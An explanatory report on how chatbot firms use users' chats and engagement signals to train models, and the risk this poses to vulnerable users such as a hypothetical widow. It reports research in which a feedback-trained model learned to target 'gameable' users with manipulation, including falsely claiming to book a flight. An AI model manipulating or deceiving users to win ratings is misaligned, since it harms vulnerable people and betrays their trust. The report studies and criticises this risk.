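# Training chatbots on users' conversations and the risks to vulnerable users

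## How chatbots are trained and where users' conversations enter

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Some, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Meta AI, are general assistants. Others are companion chatbots, which companies such as Replika and Character.AI offer as a friend, partner or character for ongoing personal conversation. People ask these programs about recipes and homework, and also talk to them about grief, debt and loneliness. The companies store the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, with data about the account and the time, in a conversation log. Many companies use these logs to build the next version of their chatbot.

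Developers train chatbots on users' conversations because real conversations show where the chatbot fails. But if a company trains its chatbot to produce more of what users like, or more of what keeps them talking, the training may favour replies that please a lonely person but harm them, even though nobody at the company wanted this. Whether that can happen depends on how the training works.

### The stages of training

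A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ...". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, so that likely words such as "right" or "around" become more probable. This first stage, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and produces a base model. A base model writes fluently and draws on a great deal of information, but it has not yet been trained to hold a conversation, so it may follow a sad message with another sad message as readily as with an answer.

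In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers collect example dialogues that show how the chatbot should reply and continue training on this much smaller set. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as drawing out and shaping abilities the model already has, more than adding new ones. This stage begins to determine whether a chatbot responds to grief with advice, sympathy or a helpline number.

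Comparing two replies is quicker than writing an ideal one, so developers show people two answers to the same conversation and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores a reply by predicting how much people will like it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as inferring a hidden scale of preference from noisy choices by people who may want different things. The score estimates approval, so if the people choosing tended to prefer flattery, the reward model will give flattering replies higher scores.

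In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training makes higher-scoring replies more likely. In earlier stages the model imitated text that others supplied, but now it learns from its own output, so it can find ways of scoring well that no one demonstrated. For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as one that verifies a proof. No such check exists for whether a reply helped a bereaved person, so developers of social chatbots rely on what people approved of or what they did next.

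Users' chats can enter at several of these points. OpenAI lists its users as one source of information for its models, along with the public internet and outside partners, but its help pages don't specify which stage uses the chats. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta, gives more detail. It describes training the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with users' chats, which feed the fine-tuning, the reward models and the reinforcement learning, as well as the live tests of each new version.

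### One message and its three uses

Suppose a woman whose husband recently died writes to a chatbot, "The house is so quiet now. You're the only one I talk to." The company can use that message to change the model's weights, to store a note about her, or to choose advertisements and evaluate its product. People often confuse these uses, which affect different people in different ways.

Suppose first that the company trains on chats in the way Nie and colleagues describe. Software filters out conversations or details that could identify someone, then draws a sample, because there is far too much traffic to use it all. Most messages are left out. If hers is included, an annotator may read the conversation up to that point and choose between two replies. Both might be warm, but one asks whether her sister could visit and the other promises to be there every night. The annotator's choice becomes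 a data point for the reward model, and the user's own reaction can become another. Meta's team also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up (explicit feedback, meaning a deliberate rating) and whether the user would carry on chatting within ten minutes (an engagement signal, meaning behaviour that the company takes as a sign of interest).

Developers can then use her message to generate new replies. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to it, the reward model scores them, and the best one is added to the examples for the next round of fine-tuning if it scores high enough. In reinforcement learning, the model similarly receives the conversation as a fixed opening and must write the next reply. For this step, Meta's team favoured conversations in which the replies had low or widely varying scores.

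These steps train the model's answers, using the woman's messages as prompts. She may never notice a difference. The new weights are used for everyone, so they change the reply another widow gets next year.

A chatbot's memory feature affects only its replies to the user whose information it stores. The company might save a note that a user was "widowed this spring, lives alone", which the software shows to the model when she next writes. The note can help the chatbot avoid a tactless question about her husband, but it can also help the chatbot exploit her loss. Neither requires further training or changes the model's weights. Deleting the chat may not remove the note. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company stores saved memories separately from the chat history, so a user has to delete both. Remembered information can also enter training, because OpenAI may use it, as well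 as chats, to improve its models if the user of a personal account has left the relevant setting on.

Companies also use conversations to choose ads. An ad system can prey on lonely people through the ads it chooses, but it doesn't change how the chatbot talks. Since 16 December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see; Meta (2025) gave the example of a chat about hiking that leads to ads for hiking boots. The company does not use topics such as health, religion or sexual orientation to show ads, but the examples it lists do not include grief or loneliness. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a system, separate from the chat model, that picks ads from the current conversation and, if the user allows personalised ads, from past chats and memories. Advertisers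 receive only totals such as views and clicks. The widow should see no ads, because OpenAI's *Ad policies*, in the version of 20 November 2026, exclude conversations that reveal grief, loneliness or unhealthy emotional dependence.

Product analytics, the counting of who comes back and how much they chat, can influence a model even if the company never trains on those chats, though it looks like the most harmless use of them. Meta's team gave each new version to a random group of users for a week, kept another group on the old one, and compared how much the two groups engaged. If people like the widow came back more often to the new version, that counted in favour of giving it to everybody.

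OpenAI has separate settings for training, memory and personalised ads. A user of the free service who switches off training can still have a stored memory and see ads that match the conversation.

### Who is vulnerable, and who knows it

A vulnerable user is someone who is easier to harm or influence because of age, loneliness, distress, mental illness or dependence. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses a similar idea in its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), which covers anyone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm takes too little care. Under the guidance, vulnerability is a spectrum of risk that includes every customer. Poor health, life events such as bereavement or separation, a low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks, and weak skills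 in reading, numbers or digital services all increase the risk.

Much vulnerability is temporary. In the FCA's surveys, 46% of British adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020, and 53% had one that October, after the pandemic had begun. These figures cover adults in general, whether or not they use chatbots, and the FCA warns that not everyone with a characteristic is vulnerable. But they show how quickly people's circumstances can change. The widow would not have been considered vulnerable in the winter, and in two years she may no longer be.

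A company may also not know that a user is vulnerable. People leave things out, and the FCA notes that many would not want the label. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters for advice on health and money. The researchers put questions to three leading models of the time and had another AI model rate the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once without any information about the user and once with a profile written by professionals. For highly vulnerable users, the rating of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") without the profile to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. The researchers then added up to five personal facts to each question, using either the facts people said they would be most likely to mention or those professionals thought most relevant to safety. Neither version fully closed the gap. The researchers did not validate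 the AI judge against human experts on a large scale, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Their questions were also about debt and illness, not companionship.

However, companies cannot always defend themselves by saying they don't know which users are vulnerable. To keep ads away from lonely people, OpenAI needs software that recognises loneliness in a conversation, and a company that can do this for ads could do it for other purposes. Such software cannot identify a widow who never mentions her husband and only asks for dinner recipes for one.

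### Exploitation without an exploiter's plan

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. The unfairness is essential, since a chess player who exploits a weak defence wrongs no one. In everyday speech the word also suggests intent, which fits poorly with a training process in which a score guides thousands of small adjustments.

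Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward during training, whatever the designers intended. An incentive doesn't show that the system will behave that way, because training may never find the behaviour. They also distinguish behaviour that occurs by chance from behaviour that forms a regular pattern. They discuss a definition of harm in which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it.

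Systematic exploitation of vulnerable users can then mean that a chatbot regularly gives these users replies that take advantage of their vulnerability because its training rewarded such replies, and that the company gains ratings, use or revenue from them while the users end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. This definition does not depend on what anyone wanted. A single odd reply does not meet it, and neither does a chatbot that lonely people use heavily and benefit from.

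The definition describes a pattern that a company may not have chosen, and it leaves open whether the company is to blame. But Carroll and colleagues insist that designers stay responsible for the safety of what they build, and a company that finds the pattern and keeps the reward unchanged has made a choice. The EU's AI Act similarly bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities with the "objective or effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets this as requiring no intention. The Act is narrower about who is vulnerable. This ban covers only age, disability and a person's social or economic situation, so a financially comfortable widow of fifty might have to rely on the Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques.

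### Four claims to test separately

The charge that chatbots learn to exploit vulnerable people from their own conversations combines four claims:

1. Companies use people's chats to train their chatbots.
2. That training rewards approval or engagement.
3. The model learns to treat vulnerable users in a harmful way.
4. Those users are worse off for it.

Documents can largely settle whether companies train on chats. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appear to train on chats by default. It is harder to find out what the training rewards, because few companies publish this in as much detail as Meta's engineers did. The charge would not hold against a company that trained on every chat it had but rewarded only accuracy.

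Experiments can test whether a model learns to treat vulnerable users harmfully. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. They call a user "gameable" if harmful means can win a good rating from that user, and their model learned to single out gameable users even when they made up only 2% of all users. Gameable users and vulnerable users are different groups, so vulnerable people bear the harm only to the extent that the two overlap. A vulnerable widow might give flattery a thumbs down, while someone in excellent spirits might praise a chatbot that falsely reports booking a flight.

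A model could also pick up harmful habits from sources other than users' chats, and a ban on training with chats would not prevent that. Paid annotators can like flattery too, and Carroll and colleagues point out that models learn manipulative language from the internet text they imitate.

Showing that users end up worse off requires evidence about their lives, ideally from following them over time alongside similar people who used the chatbot less or not at all. Transcripts cannot provide this evidence, because a flattering reply may do no lasting damage, and a chatbot that gives only blameless replies may still leave a widow lonelier if her evenings with it replace the ones she used to spend with her sister.

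## What people disclose to chatbots and how their chats are collected for training

The widow in the previous section is made up, but real people write such messages. In WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with older OpenAI models, one user began with "hi i'm feeling lonely, my parents are going through a divorce right now". It is hard to say how common such messages are because the companies hold most of the evidence and publish little of it. Researchers therefore mostly work with chats that people have agreed to share.

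### What people reveal

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, taking only one per IP address so that heavy users would not dominate. They used a commercial program to detect names, addresses, account numbers and other identifiers, and GPT-4 to label sensitive topics. The program found an identifier in over 70% of queries. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive subject that this kind of program does not detect, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

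The 70% includes more than users' own personal details. Most of it is names of people and organisations, and a name in a request for a story may belong to a fictional character. The program also mistook pieces of code for web addresses. Some of the identifiers belong to other people. They appeared in 48% of translation requests, presumably because users paste in whole letters and emails. WildChat also gave people free access in return for their logs, which may have attracted users with requests they preferred not to make elsewhere.

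Complete chat histories give a better picture of what one person reveals over time. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate theirs. Using an AI model, Llama 3.3, they found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Work and education made up a quarter of those disclosures. Mood, personality and state of mind made up 11.6% and mental health another 1.4%, which together come to about one in 22 of all the donors' messages. Donors revealed their age and gender mostly through the problems they wanted help with, and few stated either outright.

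Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found health information in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations from the same donation project. They rated 3.62% as a high or extreme privacy risk, for instance because a stigmatised condition appeared beside a precise location. Their definition of health includes diet, exercise and sleep, so the 21% covers many requests for workout plans. Both studies draw on the same pool of donors, mostly men under 35, and anyone with a painful chat history could decline to donate it.

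People seem to disclose more when they treat the chatbot as company. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that users shared more personal information in companion-style conversations and on sensitive topics, and that their disclosures became more frequent and more varied as they kept using ChatGPT. Disclosure was steadier over time among Zaman and Garimella's donors, with 52% of a person's disclosures falling in the first half of their history.

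People tell chatbots some things they tell nobody else. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a student describes typing "a long brain dump" to ChatGPT when overwhelmed, including fears that would be hard to share with a close friend. By autumn 2025, 12% of American teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told a chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts.

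### Small percentages of a very large number

OpenAI can search all its traffic, and in October 2025 it published estimates of how many users show signs of serious trouble. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company put the weekly share at:

- 0.15% of users for explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent;
- 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania;
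- 0.15% for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure, 0.15%, means 1.2 million people in a single week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same number, and 560,000 for psychosis or mania. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

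OpenAI warns that these estimates are sensitive to how it measures. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a good detector produces many false alarms. Suppose 1,500 users in a million are planning suicide, and a detector identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. A detector can also miss people who never speak plainly. The figures cover one week, and if the people affected change from week to week, many more are affected over a year. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates.

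The widow's "You're the only one I talk to" comes closest to OpenAI's attachment category, which covers only signs that the chatbot is displacing a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. None of the three categories covers ordinary sadness, so the percentages OpenAI reports are much smaller than the donors' rate of disclosures about mood and are a poor guide to how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT.

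### What six companies tell their users

The rules for using these conversations are spread across many documents. King and colleagues read 28 privacy policies, sub-policies and help pages for Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT, as of May 2025. By some estimates, these companies had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The study excluded Character.AI, so its findings apply to general assistants, not to services sold as companions.

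The researchers sorted each document's provisions into categories drawn mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act. That law gives Californians the right to see, correct and delete what a company has collected about them, and to limit its use of sensitive information such as health data. It also requires companies to publish what they collect, from where and why. The categories covered collection and use, retention, sharing, the legal basis a company claims, and the data it leaves out. The researchers took some categories from European law and added others for practices that neither law describes well, such as training on chats. They categorized the provisions by hand, and a second member of the team checked each person's work.

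The researchers' main finding is that all six companies appear to train on chats by default, but the evidence is weakest for Amazon. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the Nova chat window that Amazon may review and keep interactions to improve its AI models. Their summary table lists Amazon as "not specified".

Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely as a general practice, and all six companies seemed to keep some indefinitely for particular purposes, mainly safety investigations and quality checks. Only Microsoft listed what it removes before training, including names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they may de-identify data, which means removing details that link it to a person. Amazon, Google and Meta made no such commitment in these documents, though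 they may still do so.

Google and OpenAI disclosed that people read some chats for training, and both advised users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. King and colleagues also cite a *Business Insider* investigation in which contract workers for Meta said they routinely saw details that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chat data.

The companies differed most in how they treated children. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, though it did not verify their age. Microsoft accepted them but did not train on their chats if they had signed in, and Google trained on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from age 13 and did not describe treating minors' chats differently, so King and colleagues conclude that these companies probably train on teenagers' chats by default. They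 count four of the six companies as appearing to use children's chats.

This evidence shows what companies reserve the right to do. Their policies often use the word "may", which King and colleagues treat as a yes unless the company explicitly rules the practice out. That is a sensible warning for users, but a company whose policy allows it to train on a conversation might never select that conversation for training.

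### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic changed its rules shortly before the study appeared. Previously, it trained on consumer chats only if the user opted in. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on new and resumed chats unless the user opted out. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks online services' terms. Existing users saw a pop-up and, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), had to choose a setting by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude.

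ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025) describes the pop-up Anthropic used to ask users for permission to train on their chats. It had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to "On". A user who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to training and to Anthropic keeping the data for five years instead of 30 days.

OpenAI's switch is labeled "Improve the model for everyone" and is on by default for personal accounts, including paid ones, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Turning it off affects only new conversations. Voice chats have a separate control. Users can also open a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not train on but may keep for up to 30 days.

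The table covers personal accounts. The entries for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon come from King and colleagues and date from May 2025, but these companies revise their policies often.

| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Way to refuse | How long the company keeps chats | Exceptions and special cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (late 2026) | Yes | Setting, or temporary chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | May use a whole conversation if the user rates a reply, even after an opt-out |
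| Claude (August 2026; default and retention from 2025) | Yes, with a switch pre-set to "On" | Setting | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | May use rated chats and, for safety work, flagged chats |
| Gemini (May 2025) | Yes | Setting, though hard to find | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user chooses | Keeps chats that people have reviewed for three years |
| Copilot (May 2025) | Yes | Setting | A limited period | Leaves out the contents of uploaded files |
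| Meta AI (May 2025) | Yes | No clear route | As long as Meta considers necessary | Also trains on posts and photos, but not private messages |
| Nova (May 2025) | Probably | None stated | No fixed limit | None stated |

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the 30-day deletion period for a ChatGPT conversation does not apply if OpenAI has already de-identified the conversation and unlinked it from the account, or must keep it for legal or security reasons.

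Anthropic's exception for safety-flagged chats is fairly narrow. According to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company uses these chats to get better at detecting and stopping breaches of its rules, which includes training models for its safety team. Whatever the user's setting, OpenAI may train on sessions from Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive cybersecurity work.

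OpenAI now gives teenagers somewhat more protection. Since August 2026, it has moved users it judges to be under 18 into a separate version of ChatGPT, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Parents who have linked their account to their child's may be able to decide whether OpenAI trains on the child's conversations.

OpenAI does not train on chats from its business, education and healthcare products unless the organisation opts in, and King and colleagues found this to be typical of the industry. A patient who describes their depression to ChatGPT from a personal account therefore has to opt out to keep the chat from being used for training, while a doctor's description of the same depression in a hospital's ChatGPT workspace is excluded by default.

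### From a stored chat to a training example

Companies' help pages and research on public chat collections allow a reasonable reconstruction of how conversations become training data, though no company publishes every step.

The company first logs the conversation, along with any files or images the widow adds and any ratings she gives. If ChatGPT's memory is on, the software may also write notes about her. Zaman and Hoque searched the message before each memory entry in their donated chat histories for commands such as "remember this" in several languages, and found none in over 95% of cases. They also found that the notes described passing symptoms as lasting traits, so a few nights of poor sleep after a funeral could be recorded as ongoing insomnia.

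The company then has to filter out what it has promised not to use, such as temporary chats and conversations from business accounts or people who opted out. It may also remove spam, repeated text or material it does not want the model to imitate. OpenAI removes duplicates partly for privacy, because a model is more likely to repeat a passage that appears many times in its training data.

The next step is to remove identifiers. Before using a chat, Anthropic cuts the link between it and the user's ID, then filters or obscures sensitive data. Programs that remove identifiers usually combine a model that recognises names of people, places and organisations with fixed patterns that catch things such as email addresses. They replace each match with a general label. WildChat's makers had already removed identifiers once when Mireshghallah and colleagues ran their own detector on the chats, but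 it still found many, especially where people had typed carelessly. The detector also mislabelled some text. Nothing it labelled as an international bank account number was one, and most were access keys for software services. Zaman and Garimella ran their name recogniser only on English messages because it made too many errors in other languages.

The company then draws a sample, and the sampling method determines whose conversations shape the model. When Mireshghallah and colleagues sampled WildChat conversations at random, story-writing was the most common task. When they took one conversation per internet address, explanations were the most common, because a small number of enthusiasts had written most of the stories. Lonely people who chat often could be overrepresented in the same way. The middle half of Zaman and Hoque's donors had between 24 and 208 conversations each, so a donor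 near the top of that range would count almost nine times as much in a random sample of conversations as one near the bottom. If the widow talks to her chatbot every night, such a sample gives her far more weight than a neighbour who asks about recipes once a month.

Few messages showing acute distress would appear in a random sample. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages show emotional attachment. A company that wants its chatbot to handle such messages well has to search for them, and in doing so it builds a collection of its most troubled users' conversations.

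Finally, people label some of the sample by choosing between replies or marking faults. According to OpenAI's account of how it handles consumer data, the company may send selected portions of chats to outside firms for this work, under confidentiality rules. It limits and logs access. If a user opts out, staff can't read their chats to improve the model, but may still read them to investigate abuse, provide support the user requested or deal with legal matters.

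A separate group reads chats for safety. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company notifies the police when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to others. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes this group as tiny and unable to keep up with the disturbing messages. Users therefore should not assume that someone will help them just because their chats may be read.

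### Why removing a name does not make a life story anonymous

Suppose the software deletes the widow's name, street and phone number. Her conversations still mention that she is in her fifties, lost her husband this spring and teaches at a primary school in a town of 20,000 people. Each fact is common, but together they can point to one person. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that the town has 10,000 women and one in eight is in her fifties. That leaves 1,250. If one in a hundred of those was widowed in the past year, about 12 remain. If one woman in 50 teaches at a primary school, the expected number who fit the whole description is 0.25. This assumes the facts are independent, which is never exactly true. A woman who does fit is probably the only one, and her colleagues would recognise her.

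A model can also infer facts that the user never states. Zaman and Garimella set aside every message in which a donor openly gave an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and then asked Llama 3.3 to guess the donor's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. They scored the guesses with a measure called F1, which combines precision P (the share of those labelled as living in Nigeria who do live there) with recall R (the share of those living in Nigeria whom the model labelled correctly):

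F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For Nigeria, the model's precision was 0.99 and its recall was 0.75, giving an F1 score of 0.85 out of 1. Overall, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 respectively. When the model identified the right country or gender, it typically did so from the first 5% of a person's messages.

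Inferring someone's country and gender falls short of identifying them, since millions of people share both, and Portuguese is an obvious clue to Brazil. The model's errors also followed patterns. It mistook about half the women for men, often because they wrote about technical subjects, and it did not correctly place any user over 45. A widow in her fifties might thus be wrongly profiled as a younger woman. But the experiment undermines the idea that removing explicit statements from a chat makes it harmless.

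In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), Jennifer King describes a hypothetical user who asks a chatbot for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes. The company's systems infer that the user has a health problem, and the user then sees advertisements for medication. The user doesn't have to disclose a name or a diagnosis for this to happen.

Perfect de-identification would keep anyone from recognizing the widow, but it would not address this report's main concern. A model could still learn what keeps a lonely person talking, because the training needs only the person's words and their reaction to the reply.

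### Consent by default

The companies defend the default mainly by saying it improves their products. OpenAI argues in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that exposure to real problems makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Microsoft, quoted by King and colleagues, adds that a wider variety of conversations helps Copilot serve different languages and regions. The argument has some merit, because people who seek out a setting to share their chats are unlikely to resemble everyone else, and a chatbot that learned only from them might serve other people worse.

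The safety argument for training on users' chats is more mixed. When OpenAI set out to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, real conversations helped it find where problems arose, but clinicians wrote ideal replies for it. A company can study such conversations to find failures without also adding them to its general training data, so the need to study them does not justify a default that permits both.

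The companies' argument that everyone gains from shared data also fits poorly with their exclusion of business customers. A law firm would gain too, yet the companies leave its chats out unless it volunteers them. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system and recommend making training opt-in for consumers too. The companies could reply that they can exempt businesses because consumers supply enough data, which would explain the arrangement but give consumers little reason to accept it.

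Most people never change a default, especially one whose effects they cannot see. King and colleagues also object to the wording "Improve the model for everyone", which they say makes refusing feel selfish. Leaving the switch on amounts to consent only if users know what it does and have a fair chance to refuse. Under European law, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests" rather than on users' consent.

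Distress makes the problem worse mainly because of timing. The widow may have opened her account two years ago to plan a holiday, when leaving the training setting on exposed nothing she cared about. Nobody asks her again on the night she writes about the quiet house, and she is unlikely to check the settings first in that state. If she switches training off the next morning, OpenAI applies her choice only to new conversations. Distress does not take away her ability to decide, and she might be glad that her words could help somebody else, but she made her choice before she had anything like this to disclose.

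Suppose she did opt out, but a reply comforts her so much that she presses the thumbs-up button. To her it may feel like saying thank you, but under OpenAI's rules it allows the company to train on the entire conversation, including everything she wrote before that reply.

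## How feedback and engagement are turned into training signals

The widow's thumbs up also gives the company a label, a record that she liked one particular reply. Users leave most replies unrated, but they react to almost every one by answering it, asking for a different one or closing the app. Companies use these reactions as labels too, and their choice of label affects what the chatbot learns from the widow.

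### Chai Research's labels from behaviour

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, labelled replies by what users did. In one scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing after it, and the last reply or two before the user left counted as failures. In another, a reply failed if the user pressed the button for a new version. They also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

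They trained a small reward model on these labels without changing the chatbot. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. The company then ran A/B tests, randomly giving some users the new system and others the old one. Average conversation length rose by up to 70%. In tests on groups of about 10,000 new users, the share still chatting after 30 days (retention) rose by up to 30.3%.

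Irvine and colleagues write that the 70% "translates" into the higher retention, but their detailed results don't support this. They compared three reward models over the same thirty days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
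| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. A company that trains for "engagement" therefore has to choose between longer conversations and more return visits. For example, the widow might talk for three hours on one terrible night and never return, or she might come back every evening for ten minutes.

Star ratings were a poor training signal. Users gave the maximum of four stars 84% of the time, and a reward model that predicted four-star replies lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Logged user behaviour worked much better, and more of it improved the results. Ten times as many logged examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added 5. This gives companies a good commercial reason to keep their logs. Chai also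 published the 50 million partial conversations in its dataset, which it describes as anonymised. The experiment did not measure users' wellbeing.

### Meta's cycle for its AI characters

The CharacterFlywheel paper of March 2026 is the most detailed public account of such a system at a large company. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, starting from Llama 3.1, an openly available Meta model. They tested the first seven versions mainly in-house, launched the characters to the public in July 2024, and released eight more versions by the following spring. Meta may have changed its methods since then.

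The engineers' stated goal is to increase engagement, but they cannot train on it directly. They can calculate how to adjust a model's weights to raise a computed score, but not how to adjust them to make someone more likely to open Instagram tomorrow. They therefore build reward models as a stand-in for engagement, train the chatbot to score well on them, test whether engagement rose among real users, and repeat the process with the new conversations.

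Each training cycle starts with conversation logs from the version in use. After the privacy and safety filters, software removes some of the very similar conversations and adjusts the sample so that at least 10% of it is opening exchanges and no character supplies more than 3%. Annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite bad replies. The team discards pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, because otherwise the reward model could simply learn to score longer replies higher.

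Selecting conversations for training can accidentally favour intimate ones. The team first looked for difficult cases by selecting conversations with low reward scores. But long conversations got low scores whatever their quality, so this method picked four times as many role-play and romantic chats as it should have. The team then switched to conversations where the scores of several candidate replies varied widely.

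Training on recent conversations also works better than training on old ones. The team trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. Users who got the first copy engaged 10.6% more deeply than those who got the second. A company that works this way therefore needs a steady supply of new chats rather than a single large collection.

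### From a choice to a score

Suppose an annotator compares the two replies to the widow's message about her quiet house, and prefers the question about her sister to the promise to be there every night. Nie and colleagues train their main reward model on such choices with this loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Here x is the conversation together with the character's instructions, y_c is the chosen reply, y_r is the rejected reply, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Applying it to the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's score gives the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice.

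Suppose the reward model first scores the sister reply 0.2 and the promise 0.8 (these numbers are invented). The difference is −0.6, so the model gives the annotator's choice, the sister reply, a probability of 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. Training on this and similar choices raises the sister reply's score to 1.0 and lowers the promise's to 0.7. The probability rises to 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.55.

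The models that predict users' reactions are separate classifiers. The one for a further message within ten minutes is called p(continue), and others cover hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down and written comments. Their loss is:

L = −[s log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u(x, y)))]

The label s is 1 if the reaction occurred and 0 if it didn't, and u is the classifier's raw score for the reply y. Suppose the chatbot sent the widow the promise, and the classifier gave her a 0.7 chance of answering. The loss is 0.36 if she answers and 1.20 if she doesn't, in which case training lowers the estimate for similar replies. The label is 1 whether the promise comforted her or upset her so much that she had to respond, and a label of 0 could mean that she was bored or that her sister rang.

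The two kinds of score can rank replies differently. Suppose p(continue) is 0.5 for the sister reply and 0.9 for the promise, and the company adds it to the annotators' score when it ranks candidates. The sister reply gets 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the promise gets 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6. Rejection sampling then selects the promise as a training example for the next model, although the annotator preferred the sister reply.

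Rejection sampling also exaggerates slight preferences. If six annotators in ten prefer a reply, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores it about 0.4 higher than its rival. But a company that keeps only the top-scoring reply will keep that one every time, so the training examples won't reflect the other four annotators' preference. Such disagreement is common. When three people judged the same pairs for Meta, the trained reward models agreed with a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 71 to 73% on pairs where all three annotators had made the same choice.

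### Gains in engagement, and version 12

In the seven-day tests on real users, Nie and colleagues typically gave the new version and the old one 10% of traffic each. They measured breadth, the average share of days on which a person engaged, and depth, the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at all, such as the number of messages they sent. The gain, or lift, is:

Lift = 100 × (average in the test group / average in the control group − 1)

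If people with the old version were active on 2 days a week, a lift of 8.8% would bring that to about 2.2 days.

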